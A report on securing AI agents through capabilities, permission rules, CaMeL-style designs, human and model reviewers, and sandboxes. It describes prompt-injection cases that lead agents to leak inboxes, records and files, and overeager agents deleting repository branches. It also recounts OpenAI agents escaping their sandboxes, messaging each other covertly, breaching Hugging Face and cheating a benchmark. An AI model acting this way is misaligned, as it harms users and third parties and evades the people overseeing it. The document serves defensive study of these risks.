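A computer can store Anderson's table of users, files and permitted operations in two ways. One is to attach an access list to each file, which lists the people who may read or change it. When a program tries to open the file, the system checks whether the person running the program is on the list. The other is to give each program unforgeable tokens, called capabilities. Each token identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A program without a token for a file cannot open it, no matter who started the program.

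Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. Access lists make this difficult, since a program usually runs with all its user's rights. Many companies add finer rules based on a person's job or on other attributes. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that these systems still treat the caller's identity and the context of a request as reliable evidence of the caller's intent.

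That assumption fails for a confused deputy, a program with broad rights that someone else tricks into using them. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) keeps a billing file that its users may not change. A user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. An access list allows this because the request comes from the compiler, which has the right to write to that file, and the output overwrites the billing records. If users had to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, the trick would fail, because the user has no capability for the billing file.

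An agent with its user's full rights is in the same position as the compiler, but far more people can send it requests, because any text it reads may contain one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The outsider has no right to read the inbox, but the agent does, so the mail service receives a valid request from the user's account. The user still gets the summary and may not notice anything wrong.

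Capabilities alone do not solve this, because the outsider supplies only text and the agent uses its own tokens to read the inbox and send the email. A solution also requires limiting those tokens to the task at hand or tracking who gave each instruction.

Narrower rights also help when there is no attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user did not intend.

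### One tool call, from request to log

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software for running agents that combines capabilities with other checks. Suppose that an assistant running on it proposes to email a file to the user's accountant. The software does the following:

1. It works out exactly which file and which tool the call refers to, so that an alternative name for a file does not get a different answer.
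2. It looks for a capability that covers the action. Each one is marked allow, ask or deny, and may expire or permit only a set number of uses. A deny overrides any allow, and without a capability the call fails.
3. It compares the action with a ceiling for the current task, if there is one. A general right to send email does not help if the task is only to summarise the inbox.
4. If the capability is marked "ask", it shows the user a preview and waits for an answer.
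5. It checks that the call fits within the agent's remaining budget.
6. It checks whether the recipient may receive this information, using labels that record how sensitive the data is and where it came from. For some sensitive data, a person can release that exact content to that recipient once.
7. It records what it is about to do, sends the email and records the outcome. If it crashes in between, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not blindly send the email again.

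An agent's call has to pass every check. A user's approval cannot replace a missing capability, and a log entry showing that a similar action went through before does not give the agent the right to repeat it. If the agent starts a helper agent, it can pass on only rights that it has itself. The agent can also write new tools for itself, but these give it no new rights over existing files or accounts.

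In Zhang's own tests, the software completed 33 tasks without an unauthorised effect or a wrongful refusal. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed on those tasks, but much weaker evidence of how well they would resist an attacker.

### Rule languages for agents

Someone has to write the rules that such checks enforce. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example applies whenever an agent is about to transfer money, and if the recipient is not a verified family member, the user must confirm the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action or have the model reconsider.

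Wang and colleagues wrote most of AgentSpec's rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they tested. These rules caught over 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for a household robot from a few examples, and those rules covered only 71% of the dangerous cases. Newer models may do better, but a rule tends to work best against dangers its author anticipated.

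Progent's rules apply to the names and arguments of tools. When the agent proposes a call, Progent first checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool and then those that allow them. It blocks any call that no rule allows. In the email example, the rules allow the agent to read 20 recent emails and to send Slack messages to the user, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt to forward the inbox and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary.

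The right rules depend on the task, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model may propose changes later, for instance after the to-do list shows that the task requires Slack. A conventional program, called a solver, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they wouldn't, the change takes effect automatically. If they would, the change needs approval, so a hidden instruction that misleads the model cannot widen the agent's rights by itself.

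That guarantee depends on who approves each expansion. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the injection benchmark from the previous section, the attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial rules alone reduced it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, Progent reduced the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

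Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C, whose rules can also cover the order of actions, with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether each action follows a written policy. On average, agents based on small open models followed the policy in 38% of runs without a safeguard, 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. They wrote the rules for both AgentSpec and Agent-C, so the gap between those two may partly reflect how well they used each system's rule language. DynaGuard also interfered much more with the agents' work. With the largest of these models, the share of shop tasks completed within the policy fell from 26% without a safeguard to 10% with DynaGuard, but rose to 37% with AgentSpec and 53% with Agent-C.

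Kamath and colleagues also had simulated users ask for things the policy forbids. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 5 of 17 such requests in the shop, even though its instructions included the policy. With Agent-C, it carried out none.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Progent limits what a misled agent can do, whereas CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents untrusted text from determining which action the agent takes. CaMeL divides the agent between two language models. The first, called the planner, reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. The second reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

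Suppose a user asks an agent to send the budget to the address in the meeting notes. The planner writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model extract the address and sends the budget there. If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to delete the user's files, it isn't carried out, because the program has no step that deletes files.

The hidden text could still change the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a policy. If the policy limits the budget to people at the company, the interpreter refuses to send it to a stranger's address. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data and are not tokens that give a program access.

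*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which one agent gives instructions to others. The tests left out the data policies, so the results concern only the choice of actions. Across five models, the average success rate of injection attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

All the remaining attacks succeeded in the same way. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetches the records from a database, where someone has hidden an instruction to email the records to an outsider. It has them summarised and sends the summary in a message to the notification agent. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner reads the hidden instruction and adds the email to its plan. Each agent follows CaMeL's rules, but the label marking the text as untrusted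 is not passed on with the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached. After that, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded.

CaMeL lowers task success more than the other systems do. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before anyone has seen it. Ordinary agents can read the output first and then decide what to do.

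For the strongest models, this is a lot to give up for protection against these particular attacks. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But they were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests. CaMeL's protection does not depend on how persuasive the attack is.

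| System | Tested by | Violations or attacks | Task success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentSpec** | Wang and colleagues | Dangerous robot tasks completed: up to 79% → 0% | Safe robot tasks: 58.6% → 54.3% | Milliseconds of delay |
| **Progent** | Shi and colleagues | Successful injections: 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | Extra model calls to write and update rules |
| **Agent-C** | Kamath and colleagues | Shop runs that broke the policy: 62% → 0% | Shop tasks: 26% → 53% | 44% more running time |
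| **CaMeL** | Peters-Gill and colleagues | Successful injections: 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower | Exact descriptions of every tool's output |

These tests used different models and tasks, so the table does not rank the systems.

### When a small check raises task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* uses simulated airline customer service to examine why a safeguard that only takes options away, as Agent-C does, can raise task success. The airline's policy limits which bookings an agent may cancel, but the cancellation tool cancels any booking that exists. If the agent misapplies the policy, the tool makes the forbidden change without an error message, and the agent may report that the job is done. Of the failures observed with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78% were silent errors of this kind.

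The researchers added four short checks, written as ordinary code. One reads the booking's fare, date, insurance and flight status before a cancellation and rejects the call if the policy forbids it. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. With all four checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%, so the checks also made the agent more consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that experiment, and the true gain could plausibly be close to zero.

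The cancellation check produced nearly all the benefit, and all 161 of its rejections were correct. A check on baggage changes was right in only 2 of 42 cases, which shows simple code can consistently enforce a mistaken rule. Some agents also failed to recover after a block. In one task, the same check kept blocking the small model, which failed all five attempts.

The checks did not help in a simulated shop, where the tools already reject forbidden changes. Success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, largely because a programming error blocked corrected attempts. On a third benchmark, the check never blocked anything. The researchers developed and tested the airline checks on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

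Part of the gain could come from giving the agent a second chance, whether or not the check is right. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this on the same airline tasks. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 50% of runs without checks, 68% with checks in code, 57% with a model that judged the conversation and 72% with both. Sending every change back once, without checking it, left the rate at 50%. For gpt-oss-120b, however, sending changes back unchecked worked as well as the real checks. The GPT-4.1 figures come from one run of each task, but they suggest that code should handle the facts it can establish.

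Those airline checks let a call through if their own code crashes. This is reasonable when the aim is to help a cooperative agent, but not for a security boundary. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker that refers such cases for review instead.

### People as the check

A permission system can also rely on a person to approve or block actions. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before letting it change a file, run a command or use the network.

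Most of these requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate of about 93% does not prove that users were careless. But Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, and this approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. Users who see a prompt dozens of times a day get used to clicking "yes", and they can miss a harmful request because it looks much like the others.

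The obvious remedy is to ask users less often. Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox in which the agent can work without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising this way works only if they notice that something is going wrong, which becomes harder as agents write longer commands or work in teams.

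Progent needs people's attention less often, since only 6% of its rule changes on AgentDojo required approval. It is also easier to judge whether a task should involve sending email than to judge a line of code. However, the perfect result with human review came from an experiment, and someone who approves requests all day is likely to be less careful.

### A model as the check

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a language model that reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the mode had become the default on several plans but remained optional for large companies. The reviewer is meant to stop dangerous actions that the user did not intend.

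According to a summary by samsen-knowledge, the original version allowed two kinds of tool calls without review: calls to tools on a safe list and changes to project files, which a developer can undo. The reviewer examined all other calls in two stages. The first stage gave a quick yes-or-no answer, and the slower second stage reasoned about the calls that the first had flagged. The reviewer received the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent could not use that reasoning to justify a bad action.

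gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's results for each stage:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the first has stopped, so it reduces the number of harmless calls blocked but increases the number of dangerous calls that get through. Anthropic's choice is understandable, because a false-block rate of 8.5% would interrupt people often. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate for similar actions could be between about 9% and 30%.

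The miss rate can be far higher on other test cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with 128 versions of routine server jobs, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. The versions differed in how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that it should have stopped, or 81%. Some of these never reached the reviewer because they took one of the other routes. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was 70%. Another language model did much of the labelling, with human verification, and the scenarios were not a sample of ordinary use.

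Like the judges in the previous section, a reviewer that has to interpret each action is therefore a weaker safeguard than an exact rule. It may also share blind spots with the agent if both are versions of Claude. Auto mode is still useful because it can stop actions that no one thought to write a rule about, and it doesn't get tired. It may well be better than a user who approves everything.

### Permitted harm, missing rules and who can change them

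Permission systems do not prevent the misuse of a permitted action. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product to other suitable ones. The purchase is what the user asked for, so Progent would not block it. Similarly, if the planner's program in CaMeL chooses between two steps based on a web page, whoever controls the page can decide which step runs. Both systems also trust the user's request, so they would offer little protection to an employee who pastes in an attacker's prompt, unless a separate fixed rule blocks the action.

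Rules written in advance also miss cases. Of the 101 incorrect calls that *Think Before You Act* examined, 42 broke none of the rules that a model had derived from the airline's policy. These rules covered what the airline allows, while many of the mistakes concerned what the customer had asked for. Rules about commands have another difficulty, because people can write the same command in many ways. Yang's checker rewrites each command in a standard form and then applies 170 rules. It is useful for catching accidents, but it gave the wrong verdict in 15 of 300 test cases.

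Anyone who can change the rules or grant exceptions belongs to the trusted base. Zhang's list for Agent libOS includes the people who issue rights and approve requests, the tool providers, the database, the operating system and anyone who can edit the database directly. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause this process to run a command without the sandbox.

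The trusted base sometimes includes people whom nobody meant to trust. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had consented. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change, and a settings file in the project could make Claude Code run an attacker's command automatically. Claude Code read these settings at startup, so the command could run before Claude Code asked whether the developer trusted the folder.

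The failure came from the order of steps in Anthropic's startup code and did not involve the model. That order let the author of any downloaded project set rules on the developer's computer. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat such files with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

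## Sandboxes: limiting what running code can reach

A sandbox limits which files, networks and system functions a command can reach while it runs, whereas a permission rule decides whether the command may start. The sandbox's limits hold even if the command does more than its text suggests, which is common when an agent runs a script or installs someone else's software.

### What a program can normally reach

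When a person starts a program on a laptop, the program runs with that person's rights. It can read their documents and saved access keys, delete their files, connect to any server on the internet and start more programs with the same rights. A script that tests a payroll calculation needs almost none of this access, but the operating system allows all of it.

A process gets access to the disk, memory and network by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox therefore has to reduce the number of requests that succeed. It also has to protect the kernel, because a process that exploits a kernel flaw could take over the machine and escape every rule the kernel enforces.

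### Four strengths of isolation

The lightest sandboxes use the kernel's rules for processes. Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, restricts what a process may read, write and connect to. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a process a reduced view of the files and network, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. The process still makes its remaining calls to the computer's real kernel, so gVisor's documentation describes it as "only one system call away from host compromise". Seccomp is also hard to apply strictly to an agent that runs many different programs, because a filter that suits any program must leave most calls open.

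A container goes further and gives a program its own file system, list of processes and network connection. People use containers mainly because they make software run the same way on different machines. How well a container isolates a program depends on its settings. An operator can start a container with no network, read-only files and a cap on memory, or can give it access to the user's whole home folder. In either case the program uses the host's kernel, and according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the software that runs containers often has high privileges.

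gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that intercepts each system call from the sandbox and handles it with its own code, which its developers wrote from scratch. If a sandboxed process asks which other processes are running, for example, gVisor answers from its own list, which contains only those in the sandbox. When it needs something from the real machine, it makes its own request, and the host's kernel restricts which requests it may make. An attacker would have to exploit a flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code.

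A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor isolates the virtual machine from the host with help from the processor. A process that takes over the virtual machine's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. The kind of flaw that lets a program escape a container does not affect this boundary, according to the University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai*.

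| | Shared with the host | Software that must work correctly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process rules** | The kernel and all files that the rules leave open | The host's kernel | Some tools stop working |
| **Container** | The kernel and any attached folders | The host's kernel and the container software | Preparing and starting the container |
| **gVisor** | Attached folders and a few kernel functions, reached through gVisor | gVisor or, if it fails, the host's kernel | Slow file operations and missing functions |
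| **Virtual machine** | Attached folders and the physical hardware | The hypervisor and the simulated devices | Memory and start-up time |

All of these sandboxes also depend on a secure processor and correct settings. gVisor does not stop attacks that exploit the processor's design, and no sandbox protects a folder that someone has attached to it by mistake.

The order in the table is only a rough ranking. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that the code for simulated devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the programs supporting a virtual machine often have no sandbox of their own. Protection also depends on how quickly fixes reach customers. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) found that developers of the underlying isolation software typically had a fix ready on the day a coordinated report of a flaw became public, but the products built on that software took between 0 and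 more than 471 days to pass fixes on. Even the strongest design in the table could therefore contain a publicly known flaw if its supplier is slow to update.

### What isolation costs in speed

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the slowdown from process rules as minimal. Heavier designs have a fixed setup time, which matters little for a server that runs for months but can add up for an agent, which may run hundreds of short commands. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that setting up a container or a small virtual machine can take too long relative to a Python command that lasts 50 milliseconds. The paper presents a sandbox based on process rules, with a target startup time of under 10 milliseconds.

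Virtual machines are no longer very slow to start. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, Firecracker, a stripped-down design, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. However, the sandbox may still have to fetch software packages and data for the agent's code, which takes time. *Readie* (2026) reduces this delay by starting from a saved copy of a machine's memory that already contains the packages and data.

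gVisor does not slow down pure calculation, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. Simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Many agents would hardly be affected, since they spend much of their time waiting for the model. In the healthcare system that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply.

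A greater worry is that programs might fail, because gVisor has to imitate everything they expect from Linux. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared results on 74,379 coding test cases with and without gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% without gVisor, 85.18% with it at first, and 86.91% with it after the engineers fixed the differences they found. One small error in how gVisor handled a system call kept an idle terminal program using 96.6% of a processor core. The final result is good evidence that gVisor can run ordinary coding work, but the engineers made their fixes using these same cases, so unfamiliar software may still depend on Linux behavior that gVisor doesn't reproduce.

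### One command through Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox uses process rules: Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. It is off by default. Suppose that a developer has turned it on and asks Claude to install a package and run the project's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command then goes through these stages:

1. Claude Code checks whether the developer has listed the command as an exception. If not, the operating system starts it inside the sandbox.
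2. The installer starts other programs, including scripts from the package that the developer has never read. They inherit the same limits.
3. These programs can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. Even there, the sandbox blocks changes to certain files, such as the settings that Claude Code loads when it starts.
4. They can read almost everything on the computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the developer has put those files off limits.
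5. The installer has to download the package, but it has no direct route to the network. Its request goes to a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy looks for the server's name on an allowlist, which is empty at first, so Claude Code asks the developer. The developer agrees and the download starts.
6. One of the tests tries to contact another server. The developer refuses, so the proxy blocks the connection, and Claude receives the name of the blocked server along with the test results.

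Claude may then propose rerunning the failed command without the sandbox. In the standard mode the developer has to approve this, and a company can turn the option off.

The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so programs inside cannot edit its list of approved servers. By default, it does not decrypt traffic, so it relies on the server name that a program supplies and cannot inspect what the program sends to an approved server. A program that disguises its destination may get past it. A company can install a proxy that decrypts traffic, and that proxy then has access to everything that passes through it.

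The sandbox also applies only to shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and some add-ons run with the user's full access. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing. These defaults fail Anderson's first requirement, that the check must always be invoked. For agents that work unattended, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a stricter version of the process sandbox.

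### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) treats limits on both file access and network access as necessary. If a sandbox limits only file access, a program can send anything it can read to any server. A program restricted only in its network access can regain that access by changing a file that other software later loads outside the sandbox.

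By default, Claude Code lets commands read nearly every file on the computer. This is tolerable only because the commands start with no approved servers to send those files to. Each server the developer approves makes the files a little less safe. Approving a large site where anyone can open an account, such as GitHub, could let a command send out any of them.

In the February 2026 exercise, Claude sent a tricked employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, which required both kinds of access. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks work in general.

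Blocking the sandbox from reading the credentials file would have stopped the leak, and so would an egress control, which limits what may leave the sandbox and where it may go. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox with today's defaults might not have been enough, because the credentials file would still be readable and, in the standard mode, Claude Code would ask the user about the new address. The user had already been fooled. A fixed allowlist avoids this problem because it refuses unlisted servers without asking.

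The prompt also remained dangerous after the exercise. Staff discussed it in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Keeping credentials outside

A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the model does. But agents often need passwords and access tokens to do their work.

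Usually, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent's copy of git, the program developers use to share code, has only a limited credential that works with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent uploads a change, the proxy checks that credential and confirms, for example, that the change is going to the permitted branch of the project. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. An attacker who stole the limited credential could not use it to access the user's GitHub account directly.

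Claude Code can do something similar on a developer's own machine. A command receives a meaningless placeholder instead of a token, and the proxy swaps in the real token only on requests to servers the developer has chosen. The developer has to list each credential, because there is no built-in list.

This arrangement prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. An agent that can upload changes through the proxy can upload bad ones, so the checks in the proxy still matter. The protection against theft fails if another copy of the credential gets into the sandbox. Project folders often contain settings files with passwords, and Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a folder of code can expose them.

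### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox in each of its three main agent products. The choice depends on how much the agent needs to reach and how well the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical user** | Anyone | Software developer | Office worker |
| **What the agent must reach** | Files within one session | The developer's files, tools and network | A folder that the user selects |
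| **Can the user judge commands?** | Not needed | Usually | Usually not |
| **Isolation of code** | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process rules on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, the code has no access to the user's computer, and its files are deleted after the session. The sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's servers and keeps users' data separate. Of the three designs, this one limits potential damage the most, but the agent can't work on a project stored on the user's computer.

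Claude Code has to work on such projects with the developer's own tools, which a full virtual machine would make harder. At first, Anthropic relied on approval prompts because developers can usually recognise a dangerous command when they read it. It added the process sandbox when developers grew tired of the prompts and began approving them with less care.

In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts then fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. A developer who used to get 100 prompts would now get about 16. At the approval rate of about 93%, that developer would have refused about 7 of the original 100, and the 84% figure doesn't show how many of those 7 actions would now run without a prompt. Some would be harmless inside the sandbox, but others might damage the project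 folder, where the agent can write freely.

Cowork's users can't be expected to judge shell commands, so its limits have to work without their judgment. The virtual machine can access only two of the computer's folders, the one the user selects and Claude's .claude folder. The selected folder can be read-only, or it can be writable, with or without permission to delete files. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's password store. Two of the original design's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent took full control inside the machine.

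In the first version of Cowork, the software that runs the agent was also inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside had authority to grant an exception. This was safer in principle than Claude Code's arrangement, but if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working completely. Anthropic moved the agent software out and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. The company considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the code. It also moved local add-ons out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. These add-ons now run outside the virtual machine's limits, like any other software the user installs.

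### Lost functions and lost visibility

Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database clients, which try to connect directly instead of through the proxy. On a Mac, git cannot use one of its two common ways of connecting to a server. The developer can usually get a tool working by listing it as an exception, but the tool then runs with the developer's full access. The sandbox therefore tends to get weaker as people use it for more kinds of work.

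Others may not use a sandbox at all. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from the researcher's professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and a university course, so Prasakis treats the result as anecdotal. Still, one would expect these users to be more careful than average. When a sandbox is off by default, it doesn't protect users who never turn it on.

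Stronger isolation can also hide an agent from a company's security software. Many companies install software on employees' computers that watches for suspicious programs and files. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor the agent. The virtual machine that isolates the agent also blocks the security software, so all of the agent's code appears as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. If an agent damages the files in its folder, the company may be able to reconstruct what happened from the logs, but its security software will have had no chance to prevent the damage.

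## How sandboxes around AI agents have failed

Claude Cowork's virtual machine keeps the agent away from most of the user's computer. But an attacker could use the agent to steal files from the folder the user had selected, through a connection that Anthropic had deliberately allowed. Several other failures that became public in 2026 also involved such connections. An agent with no outside access is of little use, so its operators connect it to a few services, and those services often do more than the operators intended.

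### An approved address

Cowork's network traffic goes through a proxy with an allowlist. The list has to include Anthropic's service, because Cowork cannot work without the model. An outside party reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

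The proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule permitted more than Anthropic had realised. The company had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes the list as a "capability grant", because approving an address approves every function available there. The service that runs the model also stores files for anyone with an account, so the entry that permitted requests to the model also permitted uploads to strangers' accounts.

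The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, a gym agent's permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

Anthropic narrowed the permission by adding another proxy, which checks traffic to the company's service. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works from inside. The new proxy runs in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. Enforcing the rule therefore depends on trusting the virtual machine's own operating system.

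Anthropic could make this repair because it runs both the agent and the service, so it could mark legitimate requests in a way that can be checked. A company that approves a file storage or code-sharing site run by someone else may have no such mark to check, and then has to either allow the entire service or block it.

### The package service at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, and mostly from one another, found a way to reach the internet and each other. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

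OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that worked in sandboxes, which were virtual computers in the cloud. OpenAI switched off internet access for some tasks, but the agents still needed to install software packages. OpenAI therefore let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, a commercial package service that it ran on its own network. Artifactory had an internet connection so that it could download packages.

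The isolation therefore depended on Artifactory fetching packages and doing nothing else for the agents. Flaws in Artifactory let the agents send other requests through it to the internet. Many agents could also write to it, and they used it to leave messages for each other.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| **12 May** | Left the first note for other agents, during a training run | |
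| **26 May** | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed messages and internet access in late May |
| **26 June** | Gained administrator rights over the service | |
| **4–8 July** | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed its evaluations |
| **8 July** | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
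| **10–12 July** | Found exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face | |
| **13–19 July** | Moved through OpenAI's internal network and took control of a research cluster | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| **19–21 July** | | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it announced its part in the attack |

OpenAI's first repair lasted less than a day. The company had removed exposed credentials, tightened access and closed a known flaw, but the rebuilt service still connected the sandboxes to the internet, and the agents found other flaws in it. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI rebuilt the machine without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

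The July evaluations used ExploitGym, a difficult test in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that got stuck began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. An internal research model did most of this. Agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

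Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation. It reported the attack to the local police before it knew the source, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Booth considers the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and points out that the same behavior in a hospital or power grid could have done much more damage.

### What OpenAI gives as the causes

OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had turned to forbidden strategies because their tasks were too hard, and that training had encouraged this. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of tools became more common, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased.

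The test itself made matters worse. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. Some had read the test's published description, which led agents to believe that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of intrusion into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

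OpenAI also says it had left off protections that its models have when customers use them, namely standing instructions, a harness and automatic reviewers. In a test built after the incident, the customer version of the harness and instructions made the model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure, but did not rule out an attack.

OpenAI also had not switched on its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because some of the agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised. But OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight, and the monitors work only if the model's reasoning reveals its plans.

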